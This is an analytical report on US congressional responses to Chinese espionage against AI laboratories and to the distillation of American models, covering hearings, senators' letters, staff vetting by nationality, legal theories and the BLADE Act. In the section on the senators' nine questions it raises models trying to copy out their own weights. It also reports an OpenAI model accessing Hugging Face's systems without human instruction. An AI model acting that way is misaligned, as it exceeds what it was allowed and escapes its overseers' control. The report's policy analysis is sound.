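By his count, the Justice Department brings only ten to twenty economic espionage cases a year, though there are thousands of incidents. Companies often don't report a theft because they fear losing access to the Chinese market or seeing their share price fall. An accounting rule also makes it easier not to report, because American companies must disclose a potential loss when it is probable and they can estimate it, and hardly anyone can estimate what a stolen design will be worth to a rival in ten years.

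Lyons made ten proposals to change these incentives. A company that reported state-sponsored theft would receive a share of the fines. Foreign companies that knowingly benefited from stolen secrets would automatically go on the Entity List, and their products could not enter the United States. The most far-reaching proposal copies the law against material support for terrorists. The executive branch would designate particular recruitment programmes, investors and front companies as espionage organisations, and anyone who knowingly took money from one would commit a crime. Prosecutors would no longer have to prove the theft of a specific secret, which would make the law much easier to enforce. But prosecutors could also charge a researcher who had accepted a salary and passed on no secrets.

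Most of this applies better to insiders and hackers than to someone who copies a model by paying for its answers. Lyons's proposals on staff vetting are the most relevant to AI laboratories. He wants federal law to authorise technology companies to check employees for foreign ownership, control or influence, and to override a California statute that requires employers to tell job applicants about background reports, obtain their consent, and let them have a copy. Lyons argues that a counterintelligence assessment should not be shared with its subject. Sharing it would show a real spy what had given him away, but an innocent applicant who cannot see the report cannot correct it, and might lose a job because of a cousin's employer or another person with the same name.

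Toner agreed that employment law may discourage the intensive vetting and monitoring that serious protection against insiders requires. She too asked Congress to consider removing legal barriers, provided that companies use a "scalpel" to identify particular people who should not have access, and not a "sledgehammer" of measures against immigrants. Lyons similarly distinguished the Chinese party-state from Chinese people, who he said were often its first victims. Neither explained how an employer would tell in practice which staff were at risk.

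Cohen objected to how the committee had framed its subject. Tillis had opened the hearing by putting the annual cost of Chinese theft at $400 billion to $600 billion. Cohen (2026), in *Practical Proposals to Address Intellectual Property Misappropriation from China*, said he had resigned as an adviser to a commission that estimated the losses at $300 billion or more, because he thought the data were overstated and many of the complaints had nothing to do with intellectual property. He accepted that theft happens, but argued that calling the problem theft leads Washington to demand prosecutions when most intellectual property disputes belong in civil courts. Chinese courts hear about 500,000 such civil cases a year and up to 19,000 criminal ones, while American federal prosecutors usually bring fewer than fifty. He thought that pressing Beijing for more prosecutions mainly strengthens the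 Chinese state.

Cohen proposed giving the Patent and Trademark Office a larger role in assessing foreign technology, collecting better data on how American companies fare in Chinese courts, and reviving the expertise that Congress lost when it closed its Office of Technology Assessment. He also wanted Congress to address state bans on non-compete agreements, which stop employees from leaving for a rival. He said that suing a former employee over trade secrets can cost more and succeed less often than suing under a non-compete agreement.

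Noncompete agreements bear directly on the algorithmic secrets that Toner described, because no access control can remove an idea from a researcher's memory. California, where most of the leading laboratories are, refuses to enforce almost all of these agreements. Allowing them would slow the spread of ideas to China only if an American court could reach the former employee or the new employer, and it would also restrict researchers from moving to another American laboratory.

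Democrats and some Republicans used the hearing to raise other complaints. Dick Durbin of Illinois, the ranking member, condemned the Trump administration for trying to cancel research grants and fire scientists, according to his office's *Durbin Delivers Opening Statement During Senate Judiciary Committee Hearing* (2026). He also questioned Toner about the president's decision to sell American AI chips to China. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, asked why the government should help American AI companies if they meant to displace millions of workers. Toner replied that as long as the government had so little control over how companies develop AI, the winner of any race between the United States and China would be AI. IPWatchdog also reported that she told Durbin the mismatch between the technology's strategic importance and the government's small part in developing it was "truly unprecedented".

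### The letters and an earlier one to Meta

Grassley and Banks sent their letters on 29 April to the chief executives of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and xAI. Former OpenAI executives Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati run Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab, respectively. The standard text in the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026) sets a deadline of 26 May for written answers. Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards*, the first report of the letters, gave the deadline as 20 May, perhaps from an earlier version.

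The letters did not mention a subpoena, which would have needed Durbin's agreement or a committee vote. In their last question, the senators asked what help the companies wanted from the government, which also made the letters less hostile than a formal investigation.

The senators based their case on Ding's conviction and on an unnamed report of April 2025, probably by the consultancy Gladstone AI. According to Legis1, Gladstone's investigation that month found American laboratories "perilously vulnerable" to Chinese theft. The senators cited the report's claim that China's Ministry of State Security targets ethnic Chinese as a matter of policy, and that people with relatives or money in mainland China are particularly open to pressure. They wrote that model weights need special protection because stealing them is more like stealing the finished product than stealing a blueprint.

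Senators had written to an AI company about leaked weights before. In February 2023, Meta shared a language model called LLaMA with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights on a file-sharing network. That June, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to ask how Meta had assessed the risks before distributing the model. They were mainly worried about spam, fraud and malware. A month later, Meta let companies and researchers download the weights of the next version, Llama 2.

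In 2024, RAND, a research institute, counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to one company after such a leak. Grassley and Banks wrote to nine companies to try to find weaknesses before a spy did. They cited no theft of model weights, since the best-known material Ding took was chip designs.

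### The nine questions

| What the senators asked | What an answer would show | Main threat |
|---|---|---|
| 1. How the company vets staff, detects insider threats and monitors people with privileged access | Whether checks end at hiring or continue afterwards | Insiders |
| 2. Which insider weaknesses AI companies have in common, and which remedies matter most | Problems that a company might admit for the industry but not for itself | Insiders |
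| 3. Whether it can "robustly secure" weights and other sensitive insights from Chinese actors, and if not, what it needs | How far its defences fall short of a state's spies | Hackers and insiders |
| 4. How many people have direct or indirect privileged access to weights or "weight-adjacent assets", and how the number has changed | How many people a spy could recruit, or whose passwords a hacker could steal | Hackers and insiders |
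| 5. How many Chinese nationals it employs, how many have such access, and how that number has changed | How many people with access Beijing might pressure, on the senators' reasoning | Coerced insiders |
| 6. Which roles it closes to Chinese nationals, and how it screens people in its most sensitive roles | Whether it restricts access by nationality, by individual checks, or by both | Insiders |
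| 7. When it would tell the government that a foreign-linked actor may have taken weights or other secrets | Whether officials would hear of a theft promptly, late or never | Espionage of any kind |
| 8. When it would tell the government that a model had tried to copy out its own weights, send secrets to China or otherwise threaten national security against its operator's intent | Whether the company has a plan for its own models getting out of control | The model itself |
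| 9. What support it wants from Congress or the government | Which obstacles it cannot remove alone | All of these |

The third question is the hardest to answer candidly. If a company says it can keep out Chinese intelligence, a later theft would prove it wrong, but if it says it can't, it admits this to investors and attackers too. The second half of the question makes candor easier, because a company can present its weaknesses as needs for better hardware, government intelligence, or legal permission to vet staff.

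The fourth would probably have produced the most useful figures, especially if they were tracked over time. A laboratory that grows quickly tends to hand out access quickly, and one careless or disloyal person can leak the weights. But the senators did not define "indirect" access or "weight-adjacent assets". One company might count only the engineers who can download the weights, while another might count everyone who can run code on the machines that store them. Their totals would not be comparable, and a company that honestly counted everyone with access would look worse than one that counted narrowly.

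Grassley and Banks asked for each company's notification policy in question seven, but they did not ask whether a theft had already happened. A company whose weights had been stolen the previous year could have answered all nine questions truthfully without mentioning it. The senators may have omitted the question deliberately, since a company will describe a policy more readily than admit to a breach, but the answer is what a senator would most want to know.

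The eighth question concerns a threat from the company's own software, which has no counterpart in ordinary espionage. This threat looked speculative in April. The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (2026) reported that by August an OpenAI model had accessed the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without human instruction, and that several days had passed before anyone identified the model as responsible. A duty to notify the government would not have helped during those days, because no one yet knew that the model was responsible.

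### Counting staff by nationality

The fifth and sixth questions are the most contentious. The senators argue that Beijing could coerce even Chinese employees who have no wish to spy. Lyons testified that a 2017 Chinese law exposes citizens to prison if they refuse to cooperate with the state, and that Beijing also pressures families and bars people from leaving the country. On this view, a company should know how many of its employees Beijing could threaten, much as a bank should know which of its staff are deeply in debt. Employers also already have nationality on file, whereas relatives and foreign investments are much harder to count.

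But nationality is a poor measure of the risk the senators describe. If the pressure works through relatives in China, it can also affect naturalised Americans, whom the fifth question leaves out, but not Chinese citizens with no close family there. People of any nationality can also be recruited with money. The American Superconductor employee whom Sinovel recruited was a Serbian engineer working in Austria, and Lyons's example of a scientist on a Chinese university's payroll is Charles Lieber, an American chemist at Harvard.

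Even if Chinese nationals were much more likely to spy than their colleagues, excluding them all would be a blunt defence. Suppose they make up a tenth of the people with access to a company's weights, one in 200 of them works for Beijing, and the rate among everyone else is ten times lower. Excluding them would shut out 199 innocent people for every spy removed and leave nearly half the spies in place. These rates are invented, and nobody outside the intelligence agencies is likely to have good ones, but the result holds over a wide range of rates. Checking everyone with access to the weights, and limiting how many people have it, would deal with spies in both groups.

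The senators asked only for a count, not a ban, but the request could still change whom companies hire. An executive who expects a committee chair to compare the nine totals has a reason to want a low one, and the simplest way to get it is to turn down Chinese applicants. Doing so creates a legal risk. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, and the Immigration and Nationality Act forbids most of them to reject refugees and many permanent residents for not being citizens. Both laws make exceptions for certain federal security requirements, but a company that restricts a role on its own judgement may not qualify for them. A frank answer to question six could therefore become evidence in a lawsuit.

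Suspicion may also lead researchers to leave, or never come. In 2022 the Justice Department ended the China Initiative, a programme it had started in 2018 against Chinese economic espionage, after critics complained that it cast suspicion on scientists of Chinese descent. In an older dispute about security rules for research, the American Physical Society accepted that there was "compelling anecdotal evidence" of espionage but argued for balancing security against openness, Physics World reported. At the April hearing, Toner called the contributions of foreign nationals to American AI enormous, and Lyons called the ability to attract talent, including Chinese talent, one of the country's most decisive advantages. Researchers who go home because they feel like suspects take their employers' algorithmic secrets with them, which is the loss the senators were trying to prevent.

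The objection is strong against using the count to decide who gets access, but weaker against asking for it once, in confidence, alongside the other questions. The senators could have avoided much of the problem by asking how many people with access to the weights had passed a check for foreign influence, regardless of citizenship.

### Replies and what followed

The senators published their questions but did not say whether they would publish the answers. They had some reason to keep the answers private, since a list of who can access the weights, which roles the company considers most sensitive and where its defences fall short would help spies. Toner had recommended more generally that information bearing directly on national security go to the government and not to the public. Congress was already holding classified briefings with leading AI companies, according to Axios. But if the answers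 stay private, outsiders cannot tell which companies replied or compare their promises with what they later did.

On 13 May, before the companies' deadline, Banks wrote to five senior officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, in a letter published in the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Senator Banks Calls for Strong AI Oversight* (2026). In April he had asked the companies what they would choose to tell the government about stolen weights or a model that tried to copy itself out of their systems. In the May letter he asked when the law should require companies to report such incidents, and what would happen under a voluntary agreement if a company stayed silent for financial or political reasons. He also requested a staff briefing within 60 days. In August he wrote to Bessent again, about models that companies had built but not released.

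The House Intelligence Committee heard the same concern on 21 July, when former officials said that the security agencies needed to devote more resources to protecting AI companies from foreign spies, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). In testimony published by the Hudson Institute, David Feith argued that during the Cold War much of the country's most sensitive technology was in government laboratories and a fairly small defence industry, where counterintelligence officers knew to look. Much of it is now in private companies, and Feith wants the agencies to protect it there.

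On 29 September, Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced a bill to make the Pentagon's largest AI contractors report on insider threats, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). On 7 October, Banks wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and White House budget director Russell Vought. He warned that a malicious employee could steal a model's weights, reveal how the armed forces use it, or plant a hidden flaw in it, according to IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models*.

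He wanted the Pentagon to ask the developers how they guard against spies, which assets they consider most sensitive, and how they control employees' access. He and Grassley had asked the companies much the same questions in April. Either the replies had not satisfied him, or he thought the companies would take the questions more seriously from a customer than from a senator.

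## Whether copying a model through its answers is already illegal

Taking a model's weights from a company's servers is a crime that American prosecutors know how to charge, but copying a model through its answers is harder to classify. Suppose a Chinese laboratory wants to copy a closed American model that the developer does not sell in China. It pays a reseller in Hong Kong, which opens accounts with the developer under invented names. The laboratory collects a million answers through these accounts and trains a rival model on them. At 2,000 tokens per answer and $15 per million tokens, the answers cost about $30,000.

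As of early December 2026, no lawsuit or prosecution over distillation itself was publicly known, so no American court had ruled on facts like these. Sarah Tishler, a trade secret litigator, told The New York Times that it was unclear whether the practice was illegal, according to *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler's Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*, a notice from her law firm, Beck Reed Riden. Existing law probably deals better with how the laboratory got access to the model than with what it did with the answers.

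### Copyright

Copyright protects the work of human authors. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington refused to let Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, register an image that he said his AI system alone had created. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026, according to a Berkeley Technology Law Journal post by Aishwarya Tiwari, a law student.

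A customer who only types a prompt is usually not the author of the answer either. The US Copyright Office took that view in a January 2025 report, days after DeepSeek released R1. According to Fenwick's *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection*, the office also rejected the argument that foreign distillation required a change in the law. If a customer rewrites an answer enough to earn a copyright, the customer owns that copyright, because OpenAI and Anthropic assign their customers whatever rights they have in the answers.

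Copyright also protects expression but leaves systems and methods free for others to use, as Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* explains. A student model can learn to write good software without reproducing any of the programs it trained on. *From Prompt to Clone* (Philipp, 2026) concluded that distillation is unlikely to infringe copyright under existing law.

A company that trains a competing product on someone else's text can still lose a copyright case. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites a 2025 ruling against Ross, which had trained a legal research tool on Reuters' headnotes, short summaries of points of law written by human editors. The court rejected Ross's defence of fair use, the rule that permits some copying without consent, mainly because Ross was building a market substitute. The Chinese laboratory is also building a substitute, but its million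 answers came from a machine rather than human editors.

Patents give developers little protection against distillation. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) notes that distillation does not by itself copy a patented method, and that the leading developers have not claimed it does.

### Trade secrets

Under federal law, information is a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means. The same definition applies to civil suits under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 and to prosecutions under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. The prosecution of Linwei Ding was simpler than one for copying a model through its answers would be, because he had copied confidential files from inside Google.

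A closed model's weights easily meet this definition, but the laboratory obtains only the answers, which the developer sells to its customers. A million answers of 2,000 tokens each would fill roughly eight gigabytes, whereas Toner estimated that a leading model's weights fill several terabytes.

The law also allows people to work out a secret by studying a product they have acquired lawfully. According to *Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do* (2026), trade secret law restricts such reverse engineering only when it requires some other legal violation. The civil statute lists misrepresentation among the improper means of acquiring a secret, so the developer could use the invented names to show improper means fairly easily. It would have more trouble identifying which secret the laboratory acquired.

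*Compulife Software v. Newman* is the closest precedent. Compulife let visitors to its website look up life insurance quotes. Its competitors hired a hacker who scraped 43 million of them, and they used the data to build a rival service. The federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, accepted that the database as a whole could be a trade secret even though anyone could see each quote. It reasoned in 2020 that Compulife had implicitly allowed people to take as many quotes as they could by hand, but that using a bot to collect an "otherwise infeasible amount of data" could be improper. In 2024 it affirmed that the scraping was improper and repeated that conduct can be improper without breaking another law.

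The quotes were pieces of Compulife's database, however, so a competitor with enough of them held much of the secret itself. A model's answers are not pieces of its weights, and the student model ends up with different weights. Tiwari also points out that AI developers sell access for automated use and so expressly permit it, which Compulife had not done. That difference matters less on these facts, because the developer gave its permission to fictitious customers.

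The developer could also claim another secret: everything the model has learned, which the developer makes available only through controlled access. Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* describes this theory, under which distillation extracts something the owner chose not to release. Toner suggested that recreating a competitor's training data through distillation might count as acquiring a trade secret by improper means.

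Hidden reasoning may be the best candidate because developers deliberately withhold it. Sokhansanj accepts that the case would be different if copiers could get the full reasoning, but sees no evidence that they have. Anthropic says that Moonshot tried. The reasoning a model writes out on request may differ from what it originally produced, so the developer would have to show that the copier obtained the original.

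A prosecutor would face the same difficulty over the secret, and would have to prove it beyond reasonable doubt. For the more serious offence of economic espionage, the prosecutor would also have to show that the laboratory intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agents. The American agencies' judgement that Beijing probably knew about the distillation would not be enough, because a government can know about a theft that was not meant to benefit it. Ordinary trade secret theft under the same act does not require proof of that intent or knowledge.

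### Contract

The leading developers forbid customers from using a model's answers to train competing models. Toner told senators that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had treated the reported campaigns as breaches of their terms of service. Breach of contract is the easiest claim to prove, but a contract generally binds only those who agreed to it, which in this case was the reseller rather than the laboratory.

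The developer can sue the reseller, but the reseller may have few assets and can reopen under another name. Some resellers plan for enforcement. One, CloseAI, lists a "ban cost" among its ordinary operating expenses, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a study of the trade by the Washington think tank CNAS.

To hold the laboratory liable, the developer would have to show that the laboratory used the reseller as its agent or knowingly induced the reseller to break the contract. Anthropic says it traced some accounts to particular researchers, which would help. If the researchers opened accounts themselves, they accepted the terms too.

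Guan's *Towards a Balanced Legal Framework of AI Distillation* lists pre-emption as another obstacle. A court may hold that federal copyright law overrides a state contract claim that does little more than forbid copying. The developer would also have to prove its loss. It was paid for the answers, so it would have to estimate how many customers left because the answers had improved the rival model.

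### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA) makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. Victims can also sue. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant in Georgia had searched a police database for a licence plate in return for money. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his purpose was improper.

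After *Van Buren*, a customer who opens an account honestly and trains a rival model on the answers probably does not break the act. The reseller's use of invented names weakens the laboratory's position, though how much is unsettled. The developer gave those accounts access, but only because it believed false information about who was behind them.

The case is stronger once the developer has banned the laboratory. Sokhansanj argues that using false accounts or disguised connections to get around the ban could violate the act. He cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court based in New York, upheld convictions of defendants who had entered other people's credentials on a public state website to obtain protected records. *Cuomo* fits best where the reseller uses stolen accounts, because inventing a customer isn't quite the same as using a real person's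 stolen credentials. A developer that suspects a particular laboratory could strengthen its case by notifying the laboratory in writing that it may not use the service.

The reseller may have committed other crimes. CNAS argues that using fraudulent credentials may amount to wire fraud, and that selling them may be a crime in many countries. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group that resold stolen credentials for its Azure OpenAI service, which customers used to make sexual deepfakes. The named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom. The suit shows that a provider can take resellers to court, though it was not about distillation.

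### Reaching a defendant in China

Even a strong case may achieve little if the defendant is in China. The United States has no extradition treaty with China, so engineers charged in the US can avoid trial by staying there. Maldonado, in *The United States Needs a Strategic Response to Adversarial AI Distillation*, thinks that large campaigns using fraudulent accounts probably violate the CFAA, but that prosecutors often cannot enforce the law against people in China and may not even be able to identify them.

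A developer that wins a civil suit can collect damages only where the laboratory has assets that a court can seize. That may rule out collecting from a small company with no American business, but not from Alibaba, which has sold to American customers for years and went to court in California in June. The developer would also need the laboratory's training records to prove that the answers were used to train the rival model, but a 2021 Chinese law forbids companies from giving foreign courts data stored in China unless officials approve.

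### Sanctions without a new law

Sanctions avoid many of these obstacles because officials can impose them without a trial. The Commerce Department can put the laboratory on the Entity List if it has reasonable cause to believe the laboratory is a security risk, without showing that the laboratory broke any American law.

The department had almost stopped adding to the list by mid-2026. According to CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026), the department made additions every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024, but none in the eight months before 26 June 2026. When Reuters asked about the pause, the bureau responsible did not answer directly and said only that it used many tools, including the list, every day (Reuters, carried by Malay Mail, 2026).

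CNAS reports that the department does not treat cloud computing or access to a model's answers as items that its export rules control. Those rules might therefore still allow an American developer to sell answers to the laboratory even after the department had listed it for copying.

Under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022, the president must name foreign people and companies that knowingly took part in or profited from major thefts of Americans' trade secrets. The theft must also have contributed materially to a serious threat to national security or the economy, or be reasonably likely to cause one. The president must impose at least five of twelve listed sanctions on each company he names and freeze the property of each individual. In *AI Distillation Attacks*, the think tank IAPS reports that the government made the first designations under the act on 24 February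 2026, the day after Anthropic published its accusations. IAPS wants the government to consider using the act against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

The act could also reach the reseller, because it covers anyone who gives significant financial, material or technological support to the theft. But it applies only if a trade secret was stolen. IAPS argues that a model's abilities, taken together, may count as a trade secret, but concedes that this would be a novel interpretation. For that reason, the Just Security article recommends starting with a new emergency order rather than the act. It adds that an existing order on cyber sanctions might cover the conduct, although that order allows only full blocking, not the milder measures.

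### The charge of inconsistency

American developers have also trained their models on other people's material, often without permission. More than one hundred lawsuits claim that generative AI infringes copyright, according to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*. After Anthropic published its accusations, Elon Musk called the company "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale," Just Security reported. According to Sokhansanj, Musk acknowledged while testifying in his suit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that his own company, xAI, had distilled OpenAI's models at least to some extent. He also said that AI companies generally distil one another's models.

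China made a similar complaint in July, when it accused American companies of training models on Chinese examples, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026). However, some Chinese developers allow this, including DeepSeek, which published R1 under a licence that expressly permits distillation.

Just Security replies that the Chinese laboratories used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts, and that authors can sue American developers in American courts, as those who settled with Anthropic did. The article mainly argues that the government has a security interest in keeping American models' abilities out of Chinese military systems, regardless of how those developers behaved.

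These replies justify action against fraudulent access and military use, but they are a weaker argument for letting developers control what others learn from their models' answers. In the case that authors brought against Anthropic, the court held that training on lawfully obtained books was fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. A developer that relies on such a ruling will find it awkward to argue that a competitor does wrong merely by training on answers it has bought.

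### A narrow statute or existing powers

Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told a House hearing in May 2025 that intellectual property law was not designed for distillation. According to Just Security, he wanted Congress to make it a crime to intentionally distil a model in breach of the provider's terms. Such a law would be simple to apply, but each company would in effect decide what was criminal by writing its own terms. The law could also cover American companies that distil their competitors' models.

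Tiwari proposes a narrower rule, under which Congress would extend trade secret law's idea of improper means to systematic, large-scale extraction meant to replicate a competitor's model, even when the copier has authorised access. Research, tests of whether products work together, and comparisons between competing models would stay legal. Maldonado also thinks existing law is not enough, mainly because it provides no regular way for the government and the companies to share intelligence.

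Sokhansanj argues that the government should use existing law against false accounts and help companies share information about them. He opposes new property rights in models' answers because these would give developers control over text they did not write and could keep legitimate open-weight competitors out of the market. Michael Ng, a litigator, told IAM magazine that developers are "not powerless" under trade secret law (Kobre & Kim, *Michael Ng featured in IAM Magazine on AI Distillation and Trade Secret*, 2026).

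The two sides are partly talking about different defendants. The table compares the Chinese laboratory with an American rival that opens accounts in its own name and breaks the terms by training on the answers.

| Existing law | Chinese laboratory with false accounts | American rival with honest accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Probably fails | Probably fails |
| Trade secrets | Improper means likely, but the secret is doubtful | Both are doubtful |
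| Contract | Strong against the reseller, harder against the laboratory | Strong, unless copyright law overrides the claim |
| CFAA | Plausible, especially after a ban | Probably fails |
| Enforcement | Difficult without assets or people within reach | Ordinary |

The larger problem with the Chinese laboratory is enforcement, because a new offence would not bring its engineers before an American court. Tiwari's statute would make more difference against the American rival, which a court can reach. But the bills before Congress apply only to foreign copiers, so they rely mainly on sanctions.

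## The BLADE Act and its House counterpart

In June 2026, Anthropic asked the two leaders of the Senate Banking Committee to penalise laboratories that copy its models. On 5 August, the committee's Republican chair, Tim Scott, joined three colleagues in introducing a bill to do that. The Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act, or BLADE Act (S. 5252), would require the Commerce Department to identify foreign copiers of closed American models, publish their names and put them on the Entity List. The president would have to freeze any property they hold in the United States. The other sponsors are Bill Hagerty, a Tennessee Republican, and two Democrats, Andy Kim of New Jersey and Catherine Cortez Masto of Nevada.

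Most of the BLADE Act's text is older than Anthropic's letter. It closely follows the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283), which Michigan Republicans Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced in the House on 15 April. The House bill would leave the penalties to officials' discretion, whereas the BLADE Act would make them mandatory unless the president issued a waiver.

### What counts as copying

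Neither bill makes distillation a crime. Both define a kind of conduct and attach consequences to an official finding that a foreign party has engaged in it. The U.S. Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026) calls this conduct a "model extraction attack". It means extracting the capabilities of a closed model without authorisation in order to replicate, develop, train or improve another AI model. The copier must also have done at least one of these things:

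- got round the owner's access controls, identity checks or geographic limits;
- used fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials;
- broken terms that specifically forbid using the model's answers to build or improve another model.

A foreign customer who signs up under his own name and trains a small model on the answers therefore meets the bill's definition if the terms of service forbid such training. The bill's title refers to large-scale efforts, but the definition sets no minimum number of answers.

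The bill allows officials to infer the copier's purpose from circumstances. It lists the volume, pattern and timing of the activity, its focus on particular abilities, the coordinated use of many accounts, and a match with another model's development schedule. Anthropic relied on much the same evidence in its February post.

The bill protects only closed models with American owners, so it would not cover copying an open-weight model or a French company's closed model. It may, however, cover the theft of model weights, because the Senate sponsors replaced "querying", the House definition's word for what happens in distillation, with "extraction". Both bills also list model weights among the capabilities that need protection. Huizenga himself blurred the two methods when he described the copying of weights and architectures as distillation in the radio station WIRX's report *Huizenga legislation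 seeks to prevent theft of AI technology from US firms*. Under the Senate wording, an intruder who stole weights to improve another model could face the same penalties as someone who distilled the model.

Officials could name any foreign person or company in China or Russia, or controlled by a company there. The Commerce Department could add other countries from its list of those under American arms embargoes. The bill also covers a foreign person anywhere who copies a model or tries to, so a company in Paris or Seoul could face sanctions. It exempts American citizens and companies, permanent residents and anyone located in the United States. The exemption would cover Elon Musk's xAI, which he has acknowledged distilled OpenAI's models to some extent.

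A separate definition covers resellers. A "fraudulent account network provider" is a foreign person who knowingly supplies accounts that let people in countries such as China use a model whose terms exclude their location. The definition exempts services that only help people in those countries reach the internet for free expression. It does not require anyone to distil a model, so a Hong Kong reseller whose customers were all students and programmers would still fit it.

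### From the investigation to the penalties

The Commerce Department would have 180 days after the bill became law to complete an assessment. Its Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the Entity List, and the other departments that help decide disputed export licences would have to determine who had copied American models, who had supplied the accounts, and which foreign government agencies had helped. They would also have to estimate the number of copying attempts over the previous two calendar years, compare detection methods, assess the economic and security consequences, and write a diplomatic strategy.

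A report to the Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs committees would be due 30 days later, with annual updates. The House bill lists nearly the same topics for its report. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which analyzes the House bill, predicts that such reports will reveal how much each Chinese laboratory depends on distillation. That information would help settle the disagreement between Helen Toner and the intelligence agencies, but officials could cover every topic listed in either bill without providing it.

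Much of the evidence would have to come from the AI companies, whose participation would be voluntary. Commerce would set up a channel for them to report copying in confidence, and would publish advice on detecting and preventing it by day 210. The bill does not require the department to send intelligence back through that channel, although Just Security assumes it would. It also does not give the companies an antitrust exemption for sharing information with one another.

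To name a foreign party, Commerce would only have to identify it in the assessment or in the routine reviews that follow. The bill sets no standard of proof and gives the accused no notice, hearing or appeal. The department would then publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" on its website, leaving out any confidential information that a company did not want disclosed.

The public list would cover only those who had carried out or directed copying "in the past year", which could leave out the best-known cases. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027 and Commerce took its full 180 days, Commerce would finish the list on 30 June 2027. The Alibaba campaign that Anthropic reported ended more than a year before that, on 5 June 2026. Alibaba might therefore stay off the list unless officials found newer copying, although the penalties have no such time limit.

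By day 210, Commerce would have to add to the Entity List the copiers it had identified, the resellers who had helped them, and any subsidiaries at least half owned by either group. The section's text says that officials "shall add" them, although its heading refers to "consideration" of listing. The sponsors' summary, *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (Office of Senator Bill Hagerty, 2026), also understates the bill by saying that it would "authorize" controls and sanctions.

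The president would have to use IEEPA to freeze the property of everyone Commerce identifies and prohibit dealings in it. This would include all identified account suppliers, whether or not they helped a copier, so even the Hong Kong reseller who served only students would be covered. The freeze would exempt food, medicine and humanitarian aid, as well as American intelligence and police work. Anyone who wilfully violated it could face up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

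The BLADE Act sets no deadline for the president to impose the freeze. Many sanctions laws waive IEEPA's requirement of a declared national emergency, but this bill does not, so he might first have to declare one or rely on one already in force.

He could also exempt a particular company from either penalty if he first certified to Congress in writing that the waiver was in the national interest and explained why. Congress would not vote on the waiver, and the waiver would not expire. The bill does not say when officials should lift the penalties on a laboratory that stops copying.

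### How the House bill differs

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) originally put the State Department in charge of the assessment. According to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the Foreign Affairs Committee moved the assessment to the Commerce Department on 22 April and approved the bill 43–0. Huizenga offered the text as an addition to the defence bill in June. That version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), names Commerce throughout and is the one used in the table.

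| | BLADE Act (S. 5252) | House bill (H.R. 8283) |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct covered | Unauthorised "extraction" from a closed American model to build or improve another | The same, but by "querying" the model |
| Who can be named | Foreign parties in China or Russia or controlled from there, and foreign copiers anywhere | The same |
| 180-day assessment | Commerce, with other departments | The same |
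| Public list | Copiers from the past year | The same, published for up to five years |
| Entity List | Commerce must add copiers, the resellers who helped them, and their subsidiaries | A committee of departments votes on whether to add them and their affiliates |
| Freezing property | Mandatory | Optional |
| Presidential waiver | Yes, with a certification and a report to Congress | None, because the president need not act |
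| Protection for research | Exempts training that the model's owner permits | The same |
| Latest action as a stand-alone bill | Referred to Senate Banking on 5 August 2026 | Approved by House Foreign Affairs on 22 April 2026 |

The House bill calls for an Entity List vote only on parties that officials identify after they complete the first assessment, but the vote is due just 30 days after the deadline for that assessment. Read literally, the bill would not require a vote on any laboratory named in the assessment itself, and the assessment would probably name all the well-known ones. Commerce could still list them under its existing powers. The BLADE Act closes this gap by covering parties identified in the assessment as well as those identified later.

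The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimated that the House bill would cost $35 million through 2031, including the cost of five full-time staff. The office expected the penalties to affect "very few" additional people and entities.

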